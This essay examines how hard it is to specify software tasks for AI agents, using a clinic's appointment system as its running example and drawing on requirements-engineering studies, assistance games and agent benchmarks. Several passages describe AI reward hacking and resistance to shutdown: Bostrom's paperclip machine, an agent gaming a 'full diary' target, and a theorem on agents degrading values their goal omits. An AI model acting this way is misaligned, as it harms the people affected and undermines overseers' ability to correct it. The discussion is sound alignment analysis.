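| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 | 4,786 |
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 | 743 |
| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 | 7.17 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 | 7.84 |
| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 | 7.00 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 | 6.00 |

The prototyping teams used about 45% less effort and wrote about 40% less code than the specifying teams, and the two groups' totals across four quality scores were almost the same. The prototyping teams did better on ease of use and ease of learning, which are hard to describe in advance. The specifying teams did better on functionality and robustness, and their designs were more coherent and easier to integrate. Kwan and Berry, in *Specify First or Build First?*, add that the specifying teams treated a new feature as "just another sentence in the spec", while the prototyping teams promised to add it if they had time.

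The experiment is weak evidence that people specify functions well and usability badly. It had only seven teams, so one talented student could change the averages. The prototyping students had 53 months of programming experience on average, against 36 for the others. Their teams were also smaller, which explains part of the difference in total effort, but they still worked fewer hours per person, about 139 against 212. A program with fewer features may also be easier to learn because it contains less.

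The mixed teams scored highest on everything, but they also spent the most hours and had better computers. Their members had helped design the experiment, and two of the three people who scored their programs had been their supervisors. Mathiassen and colleagues acknowledge the findings are not conclusive.

The task was also a poor test of tacit intent. A textbook supplied the formulas and tables, so the teams mostly had to invent the user interface, which took up at least two thirds of the code. No client needed the result to run a business. A clinic's system would probably depend much more on unstated facts.

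Later research on companies gives prototyping more support. Kwan and Berry describe a study of 29 products from 17 internet software companies, in which a panel of industry observers usually gave higher quality ratings to products that got market feedback earlier. They also report evidence for writing more before building. Across 25 NASA projects, those that spent a larger share of their budget on early study tended to have smaller cost overruns. A project that spent 4% overran by as much as 165%, and one that spent 23% overran by as little as 20%. Early study may have prevented mistakes, or it may just have produced more realistic budgets.

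Berry and Wing (1984) proposed that specifications and prototypes both work because a team that starts with either one is thinking carefully about the problem for the second time when it writes the final program. If they are right, cheap AI labour offers another way to get this benefit. An agent could build the clinic's whole system in a day, and the manager could use it, throw it away and ask for another. She would learn what she wanted without integrating anything, as long as trying each version did not take too much of her time or put patients at risk.

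### What hidden requirements look like in practice

Surveys suggest that unstated requirements are among the most serious problems in ordinary software projects. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reports answers to the NaPiRE survey from 228 companies in ten countries. Respondents ranked the five most critical of 21 problems drawn from the research literature, and incomplete or hidden requirements were among the main ones. *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements* (Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues, 2016) looks more closely at the answers from Austria and Brazil. Nine of the 14 Austrian respondents put this problem in their top five, and five ranked it first. The 74 Brazilian organisations also rated it among the most critical.

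These are the opinions of people who build software, not measurements of failed projects, and the category mixes requirements that nobody asked about with requirements that nobody could have stated. The causes respondents named most often were unqualified staff, inexperience, missing domain knowledge, unclear business needs and poorly defined requirements. The first three are failings of the people who gather requirements, which suggests that much hidden intent stays hidden because nobody asked about it.

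Goals can also change during a project. *Req-Space* (2026) cites a 2018 Project Management Institute survey whose respondents estimated that 52% of the projects completed in the previous year had uncontrolled changes in scope. Some of the clients for those projects had presumably not formed their goals when the work began.

Vincenzo Gervasi and colleagues argued in 2013 that leaving knowledge tacit is normal and efficient when both sides share the same background, but causes trouble when they wrongly think they do. Alessio Ferrari and colleagues later analysed 34 interviews between customers and analysts, and found that ambiguous remarks often helped to reveal tacit knowledge. For example, the clinic's manager might mention "regular patients", which the analyst takes to mean people who come often. The analyst is then puzzled when she includes someone who has not visited for years. She means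 anyone registered with the clinic, and unregistered patients follow different rules. An interviewer or agent that settles on one meaning without asking misses this clue to the different rules.

Writing precisely can have the same effect as a puzzled interviewer. Kwan and Berry describe an experiment at British Aerospace in which two teams specified the same security gateway, which decides whether a message should travel over a secure line. One team used conventional methods and asked the customer about 40 questions. The other also wrote parts of the specification in a formal mathematical language and asked about 60. Based on the reported percentages, both teams asked roughly 25 questions about what the system should do, but the formal team asked about 19 on data and 8 on exceptional conditions, while the conventional team asked about 4 and 3. People therefore discover some requirements when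 they try to write an exact sentence and find that they can't, not only during assembly.

### Where writing the specification first works

In some fields, people write nearly complete specifications, and these work very well. A compiler translates a program into processor instructions, and its main requirement is that the translation behave as the original does. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved this for most of CompCert, a C compiler. When University of Utah researchers tested C compilers with random programs in 2011, they found no wrong translations by the verified part of CompCert, but found some in every other compiler they tested. In 2009, a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification describes. Machines from rival manufacturers can communicate over the internet because they all follow the same published protocols.

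These systems have little need for facts like D2. A compiler's input and output are text that a computer can read, so its requirement is mostly about things the machine can detect. The people affected also adapt to the specification. Programmers learn the language, and manufacturers have to follow the protocol to connect, but the clinic's patients will not reorganise their lives around its software. Millions of people may also rely on a compiler or an operating system, so preventing errors in one justifies years of careful writing.

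Even so, specification did not always come first. The seL4 team built a working prototype in another programming language to run programs on their design and revise it. For many years, the body that sets internet standards required two independent implementations that worked together before it advanced a protocol to the middle stage of approval. Specifications in these fields can be so good partly because people have already built similar things many times.

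Precise specifications have also helped in systems closer to everyday work. Kwan and Berry report on a British air traffic information system of about 200,000 lines. After delivery, the formally specified parts needed 0.12 changes per module, compared with 0.27 for the informally specified parts. The comparison is not fair, because the informal part was the user interface, where users probably change their minds most. On another British project, a system that advised on landing helicopters on ships, mathematical proofs about the specification found 16% of the faults for 2.5% of the effort. But tests of the whole system found another 21.5%, mostly from mistakes in the requirements, since the proofs could show that the specification was consistent but not that it described what people needed.

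Kwan and Berry conclude that formal specification suits well-understood fields such as telephony, and that prototypes suit business systems whose requirements are vague and changeable. The clinic needs both. The manager can specify completely how to convert her old records and have a computer check every record. She can't specify or check the waiting list this way, because whether it works depends on how doctors and patients behave.

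### The paperclip story as a requirements failure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine, far more intelligent than people, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It realises that people might switch it off, and eventually turns them and everything else into paperclips. In *Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) treat this as a requirements failure, like King Midas's wish that everything he touched should turn to gold. They think the goal was not precise enough. They add that formal logic would remove the ambiguity, but somebody would still have to specify which real objects the word "paperclip" refers to, and that requirements engineering has no general solution to incompleteness.

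The formula fits the story quite well. The requirement is that the owner has enough paperclips and that nothing else people care about gets worse. The specification is "make as many paperclips as possible". In an ordinary factory, meeting the specification also meets the requirement because of unstated facts. The managers stop buying wire when paperclips stop selling, and nobody will kill for more wire. Bostrom's machine meets the same specification where those facts no longer hold, just as the waiting list filled every slot in a clinic where the doctors did not keep to time.

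However, the analogy fails for D, the domain properties, which Easterbrook defines as things that are true whether or not anyone builds the machine. An AI that acts on the world can make them false, and may do so because that helps it reach its target. Suppose the clinic tells an agent to keep the diary full, and D includes the fact that patients book only when they need a doctor. The agent could fill the diary by texting healthy people to suggest check-ups, which would make this false. Ordinary software also changes how people behave, but it doesn't search for changes that raise its score. Studying the clinic more carefully beforehand would not remove this problem.

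The formula also assumes that the machine is trying to satisfy S, and a failure to do so counts as a bug. Kaindl and Ferdigg accept that even a perfect specification would be useless if the system did not pursue it. They examine a later version of the formula that includes goals:

K, P |~ G, Q, A

Here K stands for assumptions about the domain, P for the plans to be found, and G, Q and A for the goals, quality standards and preferences that the plans should satisfy. The wavy symbol means that the conclusion normally follows, but new information can overturn it. All the goals in this version belong to the people who want the system. Kaindl and Ferdigg call for a theory that also covers goals the system itself forms and changes while running, but they do not supply one.

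They are more hopeful about limits on what a system can do, such as confining it to approved channels or shutting it down when it behaves dangerously. They expect existing methods to handle these as ordinary constraints. This matters if people keep the integration step to stay in control, because a rule that the agent may hand over parts but may not touch the live appointment system is much easier to write down and enforce than a full account of what the clinic wants.

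Berry considers AI that already exists and asks what could count as a specification for a task that nobody can define, such as finding the photographs that contain a stop sign. Berry proposes measuring how well the AI matches people's judgements, setting acceptable values for the measurements, and stating the context in which people will use the results. Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs contain a stop sign, and an AI returns 400 photographs, of which 190 contain one. It has found 95% of the photographs with stop signs, but fewer than half of the photographs it returned are correct. This is good enough for collecting training pictures, because people can check 400 photographs faster than 1,000. In a self-driving car it would be dangerous, because the car would keep braking for signs that were not there.

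Berry's method in effect makes a person's ability to recognize a good result into a specification, and it could work for some parts of the clinic's appointment system. The manager could mark two hundred draft reminders as reassuring or alarming, then require an agent to agree with her on new ones at least as often as her receptionists do. The method would be much harder to apply to the finished system. She has only one clinic to test it in and may need weeks to judge each version, so she will never have two hundred marked examples of whole appointment systems.

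## How does the difficulty of specifying a task grow with its scope?

The clinic's manager could probably specify the reminder feature in an afternoon. Whether eight afternoons would be enough for all eight features depends on how the choices in them combine. Three simple models give very different answers. The models use illustrative numbers, so they show what follows from their assumptions, not what happens in real clinics.

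### Adding, pairing and guessing

The adding model assumes that each feature has its own choices, which don't affect other features. If every feature contains 12 choices the manager cares about, eight features contain 96 and twenty contain 240. At five minutes a choice, she needs 8 hours to specify the smaller system and 20 to specify the larger. The work grows in proportion to scope, as long as the last feature is no harder to think about than the first.

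In the pairing model, each pair of features that might clash adds a decision. A system with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the clinic's eight features make 28. Twenty features would make 190, which is nearly seven times as many pairs for two and a half times as many features.

Most of those pairs will never cause trouble. If one in ten needs a ruling, the manager makes about 3 rulings for eight features and 19 for twenty. That is manageable, but the number of rulings still grows much faster than the number of features. This faster growth depends on a fixed share of pairs interacting. If each feature affected only two or three others however large the system became, the rulings would grow in proportion to the features. The model also leaves out clashes among three features, such as the late fee for Ms Ito, which involves billing, cancellations and the waiting list. Eight features contain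 56 possible trios, and twenty contain 1,140.

In the guessing model, the manager leaves k choices unstated, and the agent guesses each one acceptably with probability p. The guesses are independent, meaning that getting one wrong doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong, so the chance that every guess is acceptable is p^k.

| Chance that each guess is acceptable | All of 20 acceptable | All of 200 acceptable |
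|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 98% | 67% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.8% | 96% | 67% |

An agent that guesses each choice correctly 98% of the time will usually get a small job entirely right, but almost never a large one. Catching and repairing nine in ten of the wrong guesses cuts the share of choices that end up wrong from 2% to 0.2%, and raises the chance of getting all 200 choices in a large job right to about 67%. Catching and repairing only half raises it to 13%. These figures assume that every error is equally easy to notice and that repairs break nothing else. They are the same whether the manager, a receptionist or the agent running its own tests catches the errors.

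The model is strict because it counts a single bad guess as failure. If the agent makes 200 choices and has a 98% chance of getting each one right, it gets four wrong on average. A manager who would accept up to four wrong choices would be satisfied about 63% of the time.

The most doubtful assumption is that the choices are independent. Suppose the 200 choices depend on 20 facts about the clinic, with ten choices resting on each, and the agent has a 98% chance of being right about each fact. It then has a 67% chance of getting everything right without anyone correcting its mistakes, although each mistake now makes ten choices wrong. Dependence can also lower the chance of success, because two guesses that are acceptable separately may conflict. If every pair of features requires one more guess, each with a 98% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all the extra guesses are acceptable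 is 57% for eight features and 2% for twenty.

### Conventions and indifference

Agents can infer most of what people leave out from conventions that both sides know. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward covers only boxes. A person whose contract covered only boxes would walk around the vase, because law and custom add implied terms to her contract and she knows she will lose money or reputation if she breaks things.

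A single convention can settle many choices. "Don't alarm patients without reason" rules out texts at three in the morning, a reminder headed FINAL NOTICE and much else the manager would never think to list. But conventions depend on the setting. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pointed out that nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients, unless the vase was sacred to those patients. They doubted that anyone could write all such norms into a machine, and proposed building AI that could consult the norms as people do. Language models have since learned many of these norms from text.

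A task is also easier to specify when the person is indifferent to some of the choices it involves. The manager doesn't care how the software numbers its records, so any guess will do, and by definition such choices add nothing to scope. Often she is only partly indifferent. She might be happy with a reminder sent anywhere between two hours and a day beforehand, which gives the agent a much better chance of guessing right than if she wanted exactly three hours.

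### Modular design

In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon described two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever a customer phones, the assembly in progress falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, while Hora builds stable groups of ten parts and then joins the groups. If there is a 1% chance of a call as each part goes in, Hora completes a group about 90% of the time (0.99^10), but Tempus completes a watch only about four times in 100,000 attempts (0.99^1000).

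The guessing model uses the same formula, so the manager could copy Hora. She could split 200 choices into ten groups of 20, judge each group separately, and have the agent redo any that fail. Each group succeeds 67% of the time, so she would need about 15 group attempts in total. If she judged only the whole system and had the agent start again after each failure, she would need about 57 attempts at the full system. This assumes that she can recognise a good group and that good groups fit together.

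Simon argued that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that their parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them, though he added that the weak interactions still matter. Ten years later the software engineer David Parnas proposed that each module of a program should hide one design decision that is likely to change, a rule now known as information hiding. He compared two designs for a small indexing program. A change in how the program stored its text could affect every module in the design that followed the order of processing, but it affected only one in the design based on information hiding.

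Grouping features can greatly reduce the number of pairs to think about. Twenty features make 190 pairs. If they are split into four groups of five, and each group interacts with the others only as a unit, there are ten pairs inside each group and six pairs of groups, for a total of 46.

Some of the difficulty disappears. For example, reminders and cancellations cannot clash if both rely on one live diary. But some moves into the interfaces. Someone must now decide what information the diary sends to the reminder feature, how quickly it sends it, and whether moving an appointment counts as cancelling it. There are fewer such decisions, but a mistake in one affects every feature that uses the diary. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra warned that an interface adds work as well as dividing it, because communicating across it is also work. The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez quotes this warning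 in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026).

Modular design does not help with requirements that span several modules. Whether Ms Ito should pay depends on whether the waiting list refilled her slot, so the billing module needs data that a tidy design would keep out of it. A rule that no patient may receive more than two texts a week applies to reminders, the waiting list and billing together. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue more generally that the components of a task "may not be modular", in which case improving them one at a time does not improve the whole.

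Modularity strengthens the case for human integration in one way, since a manager can think about a dozen connections between modules more easily than about every possible clash. But she has never designed software, so a programmer or an agent would have to propose the modules, and might split something she cares about between two of them without her noticing.

### Is a detailed enough specification just code?

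Gonzalez uses Dijkstra's warning to argue more broadly that making a specification precise enough for an agent to build from reliably means writing code, or prose that does the same job and is no easier to write. If so, specifying a large system would take about as much work as programming it, and delegation would save little.

The main example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for it and invited people to have an agent build it in any programming language. Haskell for all shows that the document contains lists of database fields, algorithms in near-code, and a formula for how long to wait before retrying a failed task (10 seconds, doubling after each failure, up to five minutes). The document was already a sixth as long as OpenAI's own code. When Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony in Haskell, the result had several bugs, and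 after fixes it still made no progress on a ticket that asked for a blank repository. Gonzalez adds that most programs for reading YAML, a common file format, don't fully follow its specification, even though it is extremely detailed and comes with a set of tests.

The failed build is now weak evidence, because Gonzalez tried one specification in one fairly uncommon language in March 2026, and coding agents have improved a lot since. The argument about length deserves more attention because it does not depend on how good the agents are.

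In an online discussion of *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, a commenter replied that language models already produce small working programs from terse descriptions, and that the code consists of the details they fill in. More generally, this reply is that a program has to settle every choice, because a computer cannot run an undecided instruction, but a specification needs to settle only the choices that the person cares about and the agent would otherwise get wrong. For example, few of Symphony's users would mind if the first wait were 8 seconds instead of 10. The specification approaches the length of the code only if the person cares about nearly every choice in the code.

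The reply seems right in principle, but it assumes that people know which details they care about. For example, the time at which the clinic's software queues its reminders determines whether Ms Ito gets a text about an appointment she has cancelled, yet it looks like a detail to leave to a programmer. The manager would have to understand much of the design to know that this detail mattered and the numbering of records did not. So a sufficient specification might be much shorter than the code and still be very hard to write, because most of the work is finding out what belongs in it.

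Gonzalez also argues that even a mind-reading agent could do little for somebody whose own thoughts are confused. *Spec-driven development doesn't work if you're too confused to write the spec* makes the same point in its title. Breunig (2026), in *Learnings from a No-Code Library*, treats writing specifications for agents as a feedback loop in which the specification, tests and code must be kept consistent. On that view, the specification is finished at about the same time as the program, so the difficulty of writing it includes the work on all the versions along the way.

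### When the goal leaves something out

A wrong guess does limited damage if the agent builds the system and stops. An agent that keeps working towards an incomplete goal can do much more damage, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves under what conditions this happens.

In one model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that mentions only J of them, where J is smaller than L. More of any attribute is better for the person, but resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all rise forever. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its score on the J attributes and ignores the rest.

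Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The total value to them is A + B + C + D, and limited attention means that A² + B² + C² + D² cannot exceed 100. Suppose, for illustration, that A and B start at 1 and C and D at 7, that nothing can fall below zero, and that the designers tell the robot to raise A and B. The total starts at 16. At first the robot helps, and when all four attributes reach 5 the total is 20, the highest possible. But it keeps raising A and B by taking resources from C and D, until A and B are at about 7.1 and the others are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

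The theorem gives two conditions under which this must happen. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, which is true, for example, when each attribute matters less the more of it there is and some further technical conditions are met. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious harm. If both hold, a robot pursuing any fixed goal that omits even one attribute will eventually bring the total below whatever level the person names, however cleverly it works.

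The theorem does not show how the difficulty grows with scope. Its result needs only one omission, whether the person cares about two attributes or two hundred, though having more attributes makes an omission more likely. Its robot is also more extreme than most agents, because it never stops and knows nothing about what people value apart from its instructions, whereas current agents have learned many conventions. The model is therefore a poor fit for an agent that builds the clinic's software once, and a better fit for one that runs the diary every day and tries to maximise the number of filled slots.

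Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, so any gain on its goal is a real gain. They admit that this is hard to do, because nobody has a list of what was omitted. In the second, the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new goal or switches it off. Each new goal should name the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the website example, these are A and B at the start. Once all four attributes are at 5, they matter equally, so the designers should stop the robot.

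Repeatedly updating the robot's goal guarantees improvement only under further conditions. The robot may lower an attribute omitted from its goal only where this raises one that is included. Without that assumption, the only safe instruction is to switch it off immediately. The robot must also work slowly compared with how often the person checks on it, and it must not interfere with changes to its goal. The person has to see the whole state of the world and know what matters most in it. If the robot can also hold the omitted attributes constant between updates, the process reaches the best possible outcome.

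This argument supports checking early and often rather than reviewing at the end, after the damage has occurred. It doesn't show that the person should assemble anything, since the manager could follow the remedy by changing the agent's instructions every week.

### What contracts leave open

Economists and lawyers have met the same problem in contracts between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. The promise doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, even though it looks complete. People leave such gaps because they cannot foresee everything, because devising and drafting another clause is likely to cost more than it saves, or because no court could check whether the clause had been met. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they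 know more. The manager would be sensible to do this with her waiting list, since she has never run one.

A longer contract can even make things worse. Paying teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect whatever the tests do not measure. When garages paid mechanics for each completed repair, the mechanics persuaded customers to buy repairs they did not need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that it can be better to leave an easily measured result out of an AI's goal if other important results cannot be included. A precise target for filled slots might therefore do the clinic more harm than no target at all.

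Somebody has to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In the economic theory, that authority should go to the party whose decisions on those matters affect their joint output more. This is close to the question of who should integrate, and the answer is not automatically the person. By this rule, the manager should decide on late fees and the agent should decide how to store the diary. Taken to its limit, the theory may imply "selling the firm" to the agent, so that the agent gains or loses with the whole business. For an AI, this would mean giving it the person's true and complete goals, which the manager could not write down.

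### Narrow and ambitious goals

If large goals are hard to specify, an obvious response is to give AI only small ones. In *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes two extremes of what an AI could learn about a person's wants. An ambitious learner works out the person's preferences about the distant future, well enough to keep acting on them if the person died tomorrow. A narrow learner works out the smaller goals the person is pursuing now, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone.

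Christiano thinks the ambitious version is very hard, partly because there may be no single fact about what a person wants in many of the cases it has to cover. The narrow version looks feasible. The objection to it is that people will eventually want more from a machine than help with errands, because a sufficiently clever one could make far better long-term plans than they can. Christiano replies that narrow learning may go further than it seems. "Stay in control of the AI I use" and "understand better what I want" are fairly clear goals that an AI could pursue with all its ingenuity. People could also use narrow assistants to form and carry out very sophisticated plans of their own.

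Human integration is similar in spirit, since the AI handles feature-sized goals and the manager keeps the plan for the clinic. But a small goal can still have a wide scope. "Without inconveniencing anyone" covers the patient, the doctor and anyone else who wanted that slot, and much of the clinic's appointment system exists to work out what it means. *What is narrow value learning?* uses "narrow" differently, to describe learning to behave well in one domain without expecting that behaviour to carry over to new circumstances. An AI that is narrow in this sense could learn the clinic's whole routine and still go wrong in an epidemic.

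### Long tasks with few choices

The best-known measure of how large a job AI can do is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update showed that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

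The time a programmer needs for a task does not measure its scope, so agents may not be able to handle the clinic's system even if a programmer could build it in about a week. Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes a METR task in which the model has to speed up a financial program by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips "while preserving all functionality". Programmers need about eight hours for this, but the goal fits in a sentence because the new program should do what the old one does. The same is true of some much longer jobs, such as translating the half-million lines of the Bun project into another programming language. The clinic's late-cancellation rules are harder to specify, although they are quick to program, because nobody has decided what they should be.

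Duration is an imperfect guide even to how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. It rises much more between 30 minutes and 5 hours, although the first step is a 15-fold increase in time and the second is tenfold. The time horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in how long the tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would barely change their doubling time.

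METR's results offer a rough check on the guessing model's assumption of independence. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of work, the tasks they complete 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those they complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that they were about a fifth as long. Success therefore fell more gradually with length than a constant rate of independent failures would imply, perhaps because some tasks were hard for the agents throughout and others easy throughout. If unstated choices behave the same way, the model's 1.8% is too pessimistic, but this is only weak evidence because METR measured tasks in hours of work rather than in choices.

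Agents do worse when success is less clearly defined. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found much lower performance on less structured, "messier" tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes a substantial drop when work is scored holistically instead of automatically. The newest models are improving on such tasks. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research and judged none of the evaluations good enough to use, but the best model was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

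Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI saw on its own work and 41 times what Google saw. Unstated requirements may explain part of that gap, but so may large codebases, missing permissions and tasks chosen for their difficulty.

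None of this evidence measures how much harder specifying becomes as scope grows. METR varies the length of tasks, the omitted-attributes theorem is pure mathematics, and Gonzalez tried a single specification. The growth rates in the three models therefore remain assumptions. To test them, a researcher could ask the same clients to specify jobs containing 10, 50 and 250 choices that matter to them, then count the hours they spent writing and the choices that still came out wrong. Counting the choices would be the hard part, because clients discover some of them only by using the result. Experiments that delete information from a complete task avoid this problem because the researcher knows exactly what is missing.

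## Can an AI agent recover what the person left unsaid?

In 2026, several groups ran experiments in which they deleted instructions from complete tasks, mostly coding tasks, and let agents ask questions about what was missing. The agents recovered a good deal of it. But every deleted requirement had already been written down, so the results are better evidence that agents can recover what people leave unsaid than that they can help with what people have not yet decided.

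An agent can fill a gap by asking the person or by inferring the answer. If it doesn't know whether the clinic sends texts on Sundays, for example, it could ask the manager, look through last year's messages, or assume that the clinic does what most clinics do.

An agent needs context to infer what a person left unsaid. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the blogger ezyang imagines asking an agent for a simple calculator program. Automated tests and crash reports would be absurd for a throwaway script, but leaving out the tests would be negligent if the program were going out to users. A senior engineer learns which case applies by reading code and documents and talking to colleagues, while an agent that sees only the request has to guess or ask.

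### Assistance games

The assistance game is a mathematical model of an agent that helps with a goal it does not yet know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed it as a formal definition of the problem of giving AI the right objectives. The two players, a person and a robot, get the same score, which is how well things turn out for the person. The person knows what she values, written as θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches her act.

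In their example, the person and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

Suppose the robot assumes that the person makes whatever is worth most to her at that moment. If she makes two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5, and 0.25 on average. By that estimate, making 90 staples is worth 67.5 and making 50 of each item is worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each.

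Now suppose θ is really 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more.

| The person makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She does better by making one of each, although two staples would be worth more on their own. She gives up 0.02 to show the robot that her preference is weak, and gains 4.10 from what it does next. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that she should do this whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. More generally, a person who knows that an agent is learning from her should choose some of her actions to teach it. The clinic's manager might rewrite the three sample reminders that best show her taste, and leave the one she needs today for later.

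In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot also learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that only did the task well. It learned best when it assumed that the person chose fairly well but not perfectly. If a robot assumes perfect choices, it cannot distinguish between the many goals that lead to the same best action, and it learns nothing from choices it assumes are random.

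The calculations become harder as the number of possible goals grows. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a method that reduces the computation exponentially and drops the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. But twenty yes-or-no preferences still allow more than a million goals. A language model avoids listing them all because it starts with strong expectations about what people usually want.

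The model also assumes that θ exists, stays the same, and is known to the person. A recent version, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), still gives the person an objective that she knows but that is hidden from the robot. The manager has no θ for a waiting list she has never thought about, so although an assistance game is a good model of intent that a person hasn't stated, it hardly describes intent she hasn't formed.

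Disagreement among the people an agent serves causes a different difficulty. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise the sum of several people's payoffs, which gives each person a reason to exaggerate. If the clinic's owner wants late fees, he could demonstrate more enthusiasm for them than he feels, so that the agent gives his wishes more weight than the doctors'. But to mislead the robot, a person has to choose something he likes less while demonstrating, and the paper examines how far this keeps people honest.

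### What questions are worth on paid work

Language models made it practical to ask people about their goals in ordinary words. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) proposed that a model should interview the person with open-ended questions and use the answers to decide how to do the task. Until then, people mostly had to write a full prompt or label examples that the system picked. The paper reported that interviews were better at drawing out nuances people leave out of a prompt.

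Li and colleagues measured how much such an interview helps on the 100 Upwork jobs, of which GPT-6 Astra passed 67. The agent could ask any number of questions before building. A simulated client answered them, and another AI checked each answer for accuracy and completeness before the agent saw it. Li and colleagues also ran two of the lower-scoring models on the same jobs without any questions, and again with the complete requirements supplied at the start.

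| Jobs passed | No questions | Questions allowed | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-5.6 Luna built 6% of the jobs correctly without asking questions, 49% when it asked, and 75% when it had the complete requirements in writing. It lost the 26 points between 49% and 75% by not asking the right questions or not understanding the answers. Asking therefore recovered 62% of the loss caused by missing information for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Nobody ran GPT-6 Astra with complete requirements, so its 33 failures may be mostly due to misunderstanding or mostly due to programming errors.

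The scores of 5% and 6% probably understate how well agents guess. The acceptance tests run only if the software starts in a particular way and uses particular input and output formats, and the agent had to learn some of these details from the client. An agent that guessed everything the client cared about could still fail a job by getting a format wrong.

The scoring is also strict. Each job has about five tested requirements, and an agent that fails any one of them fails the job. If an agent met each requirement 90% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would pass only 59% of the jobs. Li and colleagues had a separate copy of each agent answer questions about what the client wanted. The software met a requirement 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, when the copy answered correctly about it, and 34% to 68% of the time when the copy answered wrongly. Agents usually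 understood what they were told, and when questioned, the models got only 3% to 6% of the hidden requirements wrong that the client had fully explained.

In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, on average 69% of the requirements missing from the client's first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up later, perhaps because the client hadn't thought of them before then or the freelancer hadn't asked.

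### Gaps that agents do not notice

An agent asks only if it realises that something is missing. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks that agents could already do, then ran the agents to see which deletions mattered. On 100 tasks that required outside tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task within three attempts with full instructions. It solved 47% after the deletions, and 78% when it could also question a simulated user.

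The success rate depended heavily on what kind of information the researchers deleted. When Claude Opus 4.5 could not ask questions, it solved 92% of the tasks that lacked background knowledge, although there were few of these. It solved 37% of those that lacked a rule or threshold and 41% of those that lacked an input, such as which of two spreadsheets the manager meant, which an agent cannot infer from conventions.

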